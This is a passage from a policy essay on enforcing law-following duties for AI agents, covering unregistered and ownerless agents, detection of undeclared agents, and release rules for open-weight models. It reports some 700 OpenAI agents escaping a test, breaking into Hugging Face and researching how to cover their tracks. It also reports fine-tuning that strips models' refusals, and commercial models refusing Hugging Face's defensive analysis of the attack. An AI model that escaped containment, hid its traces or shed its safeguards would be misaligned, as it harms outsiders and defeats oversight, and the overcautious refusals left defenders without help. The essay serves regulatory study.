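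An authority can reduce the harm to existing customers by letting them keep using the system for a short time, with a human approving every order, while new sales stop immediately. It should not allow this for an agent that is breaking into computers, because human approval would be too slow and the victims are outsiders who gain nothing from the agent. Customers should also have to show what they would lose. A retailer whose profits depend on the false guarantees has no good claim to keep earning those profits during a transition.

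### Hearing the company before an urgent order

EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority orders a measure against it. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterward and promptly review the order. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that extends the same rights to providers of general-purpose models. Italy's order against ChatGPT took effect before OpenAI was heard, and the two sides met about a week later.

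If an agent is attacking hospitals, the authority should clearly act first rather than wait ten working days. But mistakes are most likely with urgent orders, because the authority has only preliminary evidence and the company may be able to explain it, for example with logs showing that a stolen key was responsible. The Commission's rules on interim measures for models set no expiry date. A law-following mandate should make an urgent order lapse after perhaps two weeks unless the authority has heard the company and confirmed the order with reasons. A court should also be able to pause the order sooner.

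### Conditions for return

A company that wants its agent back on the market has to show that the corrected version follows the law, which is harder than showing that it no longer repeats the original mistake. The developer may have trained the agent on the cases in the authority's file, so the authority should test it in situations the developer has not seen, including some in which breaking the law would be profitable and hard to detect.

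No feasible test will prove that the agent never breaks the law. A corrected purchasing agent could pass 300 test deals and still make about 100 false statements a day if it handles 10,000 deals a day. A gradual return to the market limits the damage if the tests missed something. The agent might first handle 100 small orders a day with human approval, then more as the results come in.

An order could end when the company meets these conditions:

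- It has found the cause of the fault, or shown that the correction works across several plausible causes.
- An independent tester has run the exact model, prompt and tools that customers will receive, and the results meet a threshold that the order set in advance.
- Customers can no longer use the faulty version, or the company has told the authority which copies remain and why it cannot reach them.
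- The company monitors the agent for similar breaches and can stop it without abandoning customers' unfinished work.
- It agrees to new tests before any major change to the model, prompt or tools.

The authority should have to decide on a complete application to lift a suspension within a fixed period, since a slow review can turn the suspension into a ban. It also needs the power to reopen the case if the correction fails. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings against a model provider if the requested measures prove ineffective or the model's systemic risks change significantly. Under a mandate, the authority could restore the suspension on early evidence that the system is noncompliant again and hear the company immediately afterwards.

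An authority should also lift an order that it should not have made, even if the company has corrected nothing. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. The FTC had alleged that Rytr's review generator helped people produce fake reviews, but it later concluded that the complaint had not adequately shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The decision followed a change of administration and a new federal AI policy, so a removal order can end for reasons that have little to do with the product. If authorities published the evidence and reasons for each decision, outsiders could tell whether an order was lifted because the agent was repaired or because policy changed.

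## Finding and excluding unregistered agents

An unregistered agent is one that operates without a registration the law requires, including after its registration has lapsed or been suspended. If an authority orders such an agent withdrawn, it may not know who can carry out the order. General registers of agents are still only proposals, and so are most measures against unregistered agents. Many of these measures copy the identity checks that the law already requires of banks and employers.

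### Careless, hidden and missing owners

Many owners will fail to register out of carelessness. Two members of Congress argue in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) that an employee can switch on an agent, or a supplier can build one into its software, without the organisation knowing. A hospital in this position has nothing to hide, so it needs a reminder, time to register, and perhaps a small fine if it does nothing. Most such owners would probably register the first time a bank refused their agent and explained why.

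Other owners will hide their agents deliberately, and reminders will not help. A fraudster's agent can pose as a person or borrow a registered agent's identity. The authority has to detect the agent, trace its owner through payment and hosting records, and impose a serious penalty. If the penalty is €10,000 for operating without registration and up to €60 million for supplying a henchman, anyone selling a henchman will prefer to stay off the register. The penalty for deliberate concealment should therefore be close to the penalty for the offence it hides.

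Some agents may have no identifiable owner. The authority then has nobody to remind or fine, and can only cut the agent off from the money and computing power it needs.

| Measure | Careless owner | Hidden owner | No identifiable owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and small fines | Usually enough | Little effect | No effect |
| Checks by banks, platforms and buyers | Prompt the owner to register | Help, unless the agent passes as a person or borrows an identity | Help if the agent has to trade |
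| Detection of undeclared agents | Finds agents the owner forgot | Often the only way to start a case | Finds the agent but no one to sue |
| Refusal by cloud providers | Prompts the owner to register | Helps until the owner finds another provider | Probably the most useful measure |
| Seizing money | Unnecessary | Possible after an investigation | Possible if a court can reach the money |

### Agents with nobody behind them

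Shruti Rajagopalan (2026), a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, examines agents with no identifiable developer or deployer in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She tests five liability doctrines on them: agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five fail because there is nobody to hold responsible. Even strict liability, the usual answer when fault is hard to prove, fails because a victim who doesn't have to prove carelessness still needs a defendant.

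An agent could outlive its creator, leaving no owner to answer for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI that finds its own funding and pays its own server costs, and compares it to a ship. Ships can do enormous harm while their owners are far away and hard to hold to account, so maritime law lets a claimant proceed against the ship itself, which a court can have arrested and sold. Similarly, the law could make the agent a legal person and let victims claim against its assets.

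Rajagopalan thinks legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders whom authorities could question, prosecute and replace. Making an ownerless agent a legal person would give a lawsuit a named defendant, but not a representative, assets or a way to stop the agent. The ship comparison is weak in a similar way, because a ship has to enter a port eventually, while an agent might keep its money in cryptocurrency and rent computers in several countries.

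Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed this summer to let AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. The point about money is weaker, since a law could require the agent to hold some.

Rajagopalan's alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and commercial trucks. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, a traceable history and suspension. Together they are meant to ensure that every agent can be traced to a human. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a technical version. An agent with unclear ownership could not register. An agent that lost its principal could keep working only until its credential expired or it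 went too long without checking in. Every participating service would then refuse it.

Both schemes are better at preventing ownerless agents than at stopping those that already exist. Revoking credentials can't stop an agent that never had one. But the agent still needs computers to run on, and somebody usually owns them. An authority that can find the computers can have the agent switched off without establishing who launched it.

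### Making banks, platforms and buyers check

No authority could watch every transaction an agent makes, so Hadfield would make commercial buyers of AI models, and businesses that deal with agents, verify registration or face penalties. Her precedents are employers, who must check that new employees may work in the country, and banks, which must check that businesses are properly registered. Spreading the work across thousands of companies reduces the burden on the state, and it gives providers a reason to register, because they lose customers if they don't. Arbel and colleagues would also penalise businesses that deal with unregistered AIs.

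The obvious model is banks' "know your customer" rules, which are in force and fairly specific. Before opening an account, an American bank must collect a new customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. It must then verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. A shop that later accepts the customer's card does not repeat these checks.

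A payment company could similarly check an agent's registration and principal thoroughly when the agent first connects, then look up only the registration's current status before each payment. The later checks matter more for agents than for people, because an agent can change completely overnight.

Payment companies and banks are the best place to start, because they are few, they already have compliance staff, and most agents that trade have to pay somebody. Large shopping platforms are the next best. A duty on every buyer and seller would reach more agents but would make small shops responsible for checks they can hardly perform. A legislature could exempt small transactions, or let shops rely on their payment company's check.

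The purchasing agent that invented a bank guarantee could have been properly registered, so these checks would not have stopped it and would only have given the wholesaler someone to sue.

**Who pays.** Banks pay for identity checks first and presumably recover much of the cost from customers, who also spend time finding documents. The state gets a great deal of information for relatively little money. Checks on agents would divide the cost similarly. Looking up a valid registration should cost almost nothing, so most of the expense would come from agents that fail the lookup or do not declare themselves. Funding the register from registration fees and making lookups free would be fairer than charging the businesses that the law requires to use it. A business should not be liable for relying on incorrect information from the register.

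### Government agents, cloud providers and chips

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that a government's own agents could refuse to deal with unverified agents. If a company's agent contacted the tax office, for example, the tax office's agent would ask for a credential before discussing the company's affairs. A government could adopt this rule without regulating private business, and many companies would register to keep access. It would still need to let people contact it without using an agent, since nobody should lose a benefit because their software lacks a certificate.

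Cloud providers could refuse to run unregistered agents. This would affect even agents that never buy anything or contact a government, such as one that only probes other people's networks. It might be the best measure against an ownerless agent, which would have to keep renting computers. But a cloud provider knows who pays for an account and how much computing power it uses, and may not know what the customer is running. Inspecting every customer's programs would be intrusive, and customers can encrypt much of their work. It would be more realistic to require providers to verify the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, make those customers declare any agents, and cut off accounts after a credible report of abuse. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on cloud companies' foreign customers in January 2024.

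Chips could apply the check even when no cloud company is involved. A chip might run a model only if a recognised certifier had signed it, much as some phones install only approved apps. This is the most ambitious proposal and the furthest from use. Running an agent and computing a weather forecast both consist largely of multiplication, so a chip would struggle to tell them apart. Changing a model slightly would invalidate its signature, so researchers who adjust models every day would need an exemption that others could exploit. Chips already in use would lack the check. Whoever controlled the list of approved signatures would also have power over a large share of the world's computing, which is a serious drawback for a way of catching unregistered agents. Small agents could still run on ordinary computers, and open-weight models make that problem much worse.

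### Detecting undeclared agents

All these checks are easy to apply to an agent that declares itself. To find undeclared agents, a website or bank has to guess which of its visitors are agents. It can compare the pace and pattern of a visit with those of people and known agents, and check the browser's technical details, the network address and the account's history. None of these signs is conclusive. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that some agents already use ordinary browser details and home internet connections.

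A detector that looks very accurate can still make many mistakes. Suppose a shopping site has 1,000,000 sessions, 2% of them run by undeclared agents. Its detector catches 95% of the agent sessions and wrongly flags only 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared agents | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| People and declared agents | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
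| All sessions | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 28,800 sessions, and about a third of those flags (9,800) are wrong. This is because other visitors outnumber undeclared agents 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces many false flags. If only 0.2% of the sessions were undeclared agents, the same detector would flag 11,880 sessions and 84% of the flags would be wrong.

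The share of agents also affects the cost. If human review costs €3 per flagged session, the site spends about €4.50 per agent caught in the first case and about €19 in the second. A small site that few agents visit would therefore pay more per agent than a large platform that attracts many.

The site could instead send flagged visitors a second test, such as a request to confirm the purchase on their phone. Suppose 98% of the wrongly flagged visitors pass, as do 30% of the flagged agents, some of which can access their user's messages. The site now blocks 13,300 agents and 196 other visitors, so fewer than 2% of the blocks are wrong. But 6,700 agents, about a third, get through. The site has to decide which mistake is worse, and a shoe shop would probably decide differently from a bank.

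These figures are invented, and a real site would have trouble measuring its own. It can find wrong flags by investigating the visitors it flagged, but it doesn't know how many agents it missed. The error rates will also change as agents learn to use websites more like people do. A flag is a good reason to ask a visitor for more information but poor evidence for a penalty, since on these numbers the site would be wrong about one flagged visitor in three.

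### People wrongly excluded

Wrong flags will probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who use screen readers or voice control, share an internet connection with many others, or use a VPN for privacy. If the mistakes were random, someone with 200 sessions a year would have about an 87% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, which would be annoying but tolerable. People who cannot easily use a website without an agent may suffer most, because the agent is both the reason for the flag and the tool they would need to contest it.

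Penalties can make the wrongful exclusion of people more common. If a bank is fined for admitting an unregistered agent but not for turning away a person, it will turn away too many people. Something similar happened in the United States after a 1986 law penalised employers for knowingly hiring unauthorised workers and made them check documents. In 1990, the congressional auditor estimated that the law had led about a tenth of employers to begin discriminating by national origin.

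A duty to check should therefore come with a duty not to refuse anyone without a good reason. A business could ask for confirmation before it blocks anyone, offer a way to reach a human, and correct its records after a successful complaint so that the same person is not blocked again. Large platforms could also publish how many of their blocks they reverse, although this would undercount mistaken blocks because many people give up without complaining.

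### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026, in *Security incident disclosure*, that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible or which model the agents used. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and had escaped from an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

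On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, published their independent investigation. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI had confirmed the investigation's figure of about 700 attacking agents. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the attack lasted six days, and earlier accounts had assumed one or two agents. The agents coordinated on a message board that carried more than 70,000 messages and files.

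For five days, the public could not identify the agents' developer or deployer. The agents belonged to one of the best-known companies in the world, which could easily pay damages. Some other agents that seem ownerless will also turn out to have an owner.

Identifiers could have shortened those five days. If OpenAI's test environment had attached one to everything the agents sent out, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion. Links from each agent to its parent would have shown early on that hundreds of agents had a common source. But the investigators found that the agents had done "extensive research" on covering their tracks, so the agents must not be able to remove the identifier. The company's network would have to add it, and an agent that escapes from a test environment may get around the labelling too.

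Identifiers would not have kept the agents out, because intruders bypass registration checks. Most of the proposed registers would not have listed these agents, because OpenAI was testing them internally and at least one of the models was unreleased. Better containment at OpenAI would have helped far more than a register.

The case also includes a wrongful exclusion. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish people responding to an attack from the attacker. Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead. OpenAI later admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted users fewer restrictions. This was a sensible remedy, but it would have been more useful before the attack.

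### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns a much more ordinary agent, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon objects that the assistant does not identify itself. On 31 October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

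On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected there, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She found strong evidence that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later, before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

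On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The anti-hacking statute applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court thought Perplexity had not done so because Comet runs on the user's machine and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Comet sends those servers pictures of the page, and they reply with instructions. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of a tool. It also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

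The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and to the way Comet works. It left open claims under other laws, and Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). A developer whose agent connected to Amazon directly from the developer's servers might lose a similar case, so developers have a reason to run agents through the user's browser, where websites have more trouble telling them from people.

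On 10 September, an appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. As of that filing, the latest public step in the case, Perplexity's Comet may still shop on Amazon and the contract claims are undecided.

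Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Muse of failing to identify itself and of appearing to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see users' passwords. Amazon also complains that agents like Muse bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

That last complaint shows a risk in having platforms police agents. Amazon has legitimate reasons to want agents to identify themselves, but it also profits from keeping competitors' agents out. If the law made Amazon check registrations, Amazon could use the checks as an excuse to exclude those competitors. A law that requires platforms to check agents should therefore also require them to admit agents that pass, as Senator Warner's pending AI AGENT Act would require of large platforms. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does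 not prevent Congress from requiring agents to identify themselves. Such a rule would suit a law-following mandate better than anti-hacking law, which was written for intruders and is a poor fit for a customer's shopping assistant.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), the bill would give NIST a year from enactment to publish standards for using agents securely. Organisations that follow the standards would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all their agents, verify what the agents do, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would press companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet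 them. Federal civilian agencies would apply them in their own security programmes.

Gottheimer greatly overstates the bill by comparing it to licence plates and saying it would put "a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". Drivers must have a licence, whereas companies could choose whether to take part. Each company would also keep its own inventory instead of adding to a public register, so a wholesaler could not use it to find out whose agent had sent a message.

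The bill would be most useful when agents are unregistered through carelessness. A hospital that scanned its network might discover agents that came with a supplier's software, and could then register them or switch them off. The bill would do little about an owner who is hiding an agent, unless the agent runs on the network of an organisation that follows the standards. The organisations that keep the inventories would pay for them. Some of the bill's supporters would probably benefit from that spending, including the security company Palo Alto Networks, which praises the bill in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, published by Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office.

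The bill is pending. IANS reported no progress beyond its introduction as of 21 September, and other AI bills have advanced little in this Congress.

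## Applying a mandate to open-weight models

Most enforcement measures rely on a company that can change an agent or switch it off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no company has that control, because anyone can download the files, run the model on their own computers and alter it. The developer can release a better version, but it cannot recall existing copies or see what people do with them.

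The freedom to alter a model is the biggest problem for a law-following mandate. Developers usually teach a model to refuse illegal requests late in training, and further training can weaken those refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred small updates to the weights, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards. A business can undo them by accident while adapting a model to its own documents. Some open models don't need altering before they will help with illegal requests. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped with offensive hacking without resisting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

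### How far open models are behind

Open models are only months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, a state could enforce its mandate only against the companies with closed models and tolerate the gap in enforcement. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common scale on 3 December. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only public models, and AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

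The gap in hacking ability may be larger. Barry measured it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, when the leading open model on that scale was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

These periods are short for a legal system. The AI Office may take four months just to decide whether to act on a national authority's request. Still, the gap gives regulators some warning, because they can see how people misuse a closed model before anyone can download an equally capable one.

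### Six places to intervene

Lawmakers can still impose duties at several points in an open model's life cycle. Some EU duties on developers and modifiers already exist, but the others described below are only possibilities for a future mandate.

| Point of control | Duty | Who must comply | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test the model, and hold back the weights if it fails | Developer | Faults that appear later; leaked weights |
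| Hosting | Remove a model after an official notice | Download sites | Existing copies; private file sharing |
| Modification | Test the changed model again and report the result | Whoever changes it and supplies it to others | Anonymous and private modifiers |
| Cloud computing | Check large customers and cut off reported agents | Cloud providers | Models that run on customers' own machines |
| Deployment | Answer for the agent | Whoever offers it to others | Sellers nobody can find or who cannot pay |
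| Possession | Do not knowingly hold an agent that is not law-following | Anyone with a copy | Holders who never test their copy |

### Before release

A legislature would have to decide which version of the model must be law-following. If the duty covers only the model as published, a developer could comply even if an afternoon of further training would remove the model's refusals. If the model must stay law-following after any alteration, nobody could lawfully publish an open-weight model, because no known safeguard survives every alteration. A workable rule might require refusals to survive a specified amount of further training, and a greater amount for models that could do exceptional damage without them.

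Some developers already hold models back voluntarily. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk. The American company Thinking Machines proposes to start with monitored access and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it, according to SmarterX. Staged release suits a mandate because the developer can still correct the model during the monitored stage. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release. As of August, the framework did not cover open models, though officials might add them, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

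The EU has binding rules in force. A company that offers a model for free download can be its provider, because EU law counts free supply in the course of a commercial activity as placing a model on the market. Providers of open-source models are exempt from preparing technical documentation for authorities and information for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

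A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a provider loses the exemption by making money from the model, for instance by charging commercial users. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the model's licence imposes commercial obligations on some companies that offer it as a service, so Kimi K3 might not qualify.

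The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must assess and reduce the risk, even if it gives the model away. The European Commission (2025) expects this work to continue throughout the model's life, but a provider cannot repair copies it no longer controls. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the class.

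A law-following mandate could reasonably copy the exemption for paperwork. But it should still require free models to be designed to follow the law, because a free model that breaks the law for its user can do as much harm as an expensive one.

### Hosting sites

Most people get open models from a few large download sites, so an order to remove a model can greatly reduce casual use. It will not stop determined users. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and anyone can copy them to another site, as Forkast notes. Downloading them takes about three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, so people could already have copies by the time an order arrived the next day.

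A hosting site should be required to act on an official notice that identifies the exact files, and to ask uploaders what they changed. This would be better than requiring it to test every upload, which would be impractical because sites host huge numbers of modified models and each may behave differently with a new prompt. The site should be able to keep a copy of the identified files for approved researchers and for the authority, which may need it as evidence.

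### Whoever modifies the model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind the courts, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

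The modifier's duties then cover only the modification. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the rule applies only to outside modifiers, because any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a substitute. Freshfields explains that for a systemic-risk model, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations.

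Suppose the software firm in the fraud example builds its purchasing agent on an open model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The firm then trains the model further so that the agent never turns down a deal. If this further training took more than 10^25 operations, the firm would become a provider of the model.

The firm is unlikely to come close to the threshold. In the longest tampering tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the further training used 305 million tokens (words or parts of words), about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. If the firm uses the same share, its further training will take 1.8 × 10^22 operations, and it would need more than 500 times as much to cross the threshold. Even with the substitute threshold, it would need about 185 times as much.

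The firm could therefore turn a law-following model into a henchman without taking on any of a model provider's duties. An authority might argue that the one-third figure is only a guide, and that removing refusals significantly increases systemic risk however little training it takes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes this harder to argue, because it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, which it ties to the one-third figure. The firm's role as provider of the finished agent adds few duties, since a purchasing agent is not high-risk.

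The rule makes sense as a way to spare small firms a provider's duties for a model they barely changed. The amount of computing power used roughly indicates how much a model has learned, but it is a poor indicator of whether the model has become more likely to break the law.

A mandate should be based on how a change affects a model. It could require anyone who alters a model and supplies it to others to rerun a public set of law-following tests and publish the results, which a small firm could afford. It could exempt people who keep an altered model to themselves from testing but still hold them responsible for how they use it. The main weakness is that somebody who deliberately removes a model's refusals can upload the altered model anonymously.

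### Cloud providers and deployers

The size of the largest open models helps enforcers. Few people own computers that can run Kimi K3, so most users will have to rent them from cloud providers, which can carry out checks. Smaller models can run on a laptop, so those checks don't cover them.

The duty on whoever offers an agent to others is probably the most useful of the six. With a closed model, a strictly liable seller might recover some of its losses from the model company. The developer of an open-weight model usually disclaims liability in the licence, so the seller has to pay for its own tests, buy insurance or choose a model with better support. This is fair, because the seller is the last company that can check the agent before customers get it.

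Businesses that download a model for their own use are harder to cover. Hadfield left open whether they should have to check the model's registration, noting that open models were still too small to meet her threshold. The best open models are now close to the frontier, so size is no longer a good reason to leave these businesses out.

### Knowing possession

The sample duty on possession from O'Keefe and colleagues leaves its exceptions blank. If it applies to anyone who holds a model's weights, it could cover many people who have done nothing dangerous.

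A mandate is difficult to apply to open-weight models partly because weights on a disk are not yet an agent. The same files may be law-following with one system prompt and not with another. Researchers work with base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse. A broad reading of the duty puts everyone who downloads a base model in violation, while a narrow reading lets a fraudster lawfully store weights intended for a lawbreaking agent until adding a prompt and tools.

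It is also unclear what the holder would have to know to be guilty. Anyone who works with open models knows that further training could remove a model's refusals. If knowing that is enough, nearly every holder is guilty. If the holder must know that this particular copy would break the law, a careful criminal can avoid guilt by not testing it.

The mandate would need a long list of exceptions. Safety researchers need to study models that are not law-following, and an authority needs them as evidence. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack by OpenAI agents because closed models refused to do so. A company in the same position should not have to prove during an emergency that its model is law-following.

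The precedents for such a duty are also weaker than they look. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a Wisconsin statute to show that the law often regulates possession of digital files. But that statute punishes people who take data or programs without authorisation, and the developer of an open model has authorised everyone to download it. Enforcing a broad ban on possession would mean searching private computers for files that many people hold for ordinary reasons. A ban could also leave only governments and a few companies with powerful agents.

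A narrower offence would be easier to defend. Many legal systems punish people who carry burglary tools intending to commit burglary. A statute could similarly punish anyone who possesses an agent and intends to commit a crime with it or supply it to someone who will. Prosecutors could prove intent from messages, a list of targets or an advertisement. Police could act before the agent harms anyone, and researchers would not need a special exemption.

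### Making safeguards last

If a safeguard survived further training, enforcement would depend much less on finding the people who modify or hold the model. *Deep Ignorance* tested keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. A search for suspicious terms flagged documents for removal, and in one version a second program checked some of them and kept the harmless ones. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering increased computation by less than 1%.

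The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary further training on unrelated text quickly undid some of those later safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

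This is impressive, but the models were small, and the questions tested knowledge of facts rather than the ability to carry out an attack. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a search tool could read the information directly, so the model may add little.

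Moonshot tried something similar in 2026 on a much larger model. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, hacking ability had grown as a side effect of training on general coding material and security tasks. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then used an internal test of exploiting flaws in real software to compare the released model with a version trained with the security-related data left in.

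| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This is probably because a model can work out many attacks from a good understanding of code, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Facts about a particular virus are easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking is from coding. The comparison also does not show whether further training would restore the lost skill.

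Moonshot said it did not want an open release to push hacking ability beyond what was already available, and it argued that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. An authority could use a similar standard, but it would need to run the comparison itself.

### Missing knowledge and willingness to break the law

A law-following mandate concerns an agent's willingness to break the law, but filtering limits only its capabilities. The agent that invented a bank guarantee just had to know what a guarantee is and write a convincing sentence, and any useful purchasing agent can do both. No developer could filter out enough to prevent that lie without making the agent useless for purchasing.

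Removing too much knowledge of crime from a model could even make an agent built on it worse at following the law. An agent has to recognise fraud to refuse to take part in it, and one that has never read about money laundering may unknowingly help with it, leaving the victims no better off than if it had helped knowingly.

A model's willingness to refuse comes mostly from the later stages of training, and further training changes the effects of those stages most easily. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who described such training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A developer might try to instil respect for the law from the start of training so that it is more deeply ingrained. That is worth testing, but the success of filtering is weak evidence that it would work, because keeping something out of a model is different from giving it a lasting disposition.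 When O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by also teaching the model false biology, they found no convincing benefit.

Filtering training data still helps an enforcer, because an open model stripped of its refusals will do less damage if it knows little about weapons or hacking. A mandate could therefore require filtering for the few subjects where a single crime could be catastrophic, and hold sellers and users responsible for ordinary fraud.

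### How strict release duties should be

The case for openness is partly economic. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses that might never attract a large company, such as speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses cassava disease on phones without a signal. Openness also helps safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could test what filtering does, which outsiders could not easily do through a company's API.

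The main argument for release duties is that publication is permanent, so a serious fault stays in every copy that its holder does not replace. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. Exempting open models would also reward a developer for giving up control of its model.

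The two sides are closer than they appear in public. In July 2026 the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Mozilla reports that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. SiliconANGLE reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The remaining dispute is mostly over who decides which capabilities are dangerous and how long the decision may take.

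A short test before release seems justified for open models close to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. A 60-day test would have put it 124 days behind. The delay would have hurt the businesses and researchers waiting for the model, but only until its release. As with applications to lift a suspension, the authority should have to decide by a fixed deadline. Small models that add nothing to what people can already download should not have to wait.

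## Reaching developers and agents abroad

A state can write a law-following mandate that covers the whole world, but its inspectors and bailiffs can work only within its own territory. The League of Nations' court held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. An authority must therefore ask whether the law applies to a foreign company, whether it can order the company to act, and whether anyone can make the company obey. Legislatures can settle the first question by drafting the law broadly, and many have, but making a foreign company obey is much harder.

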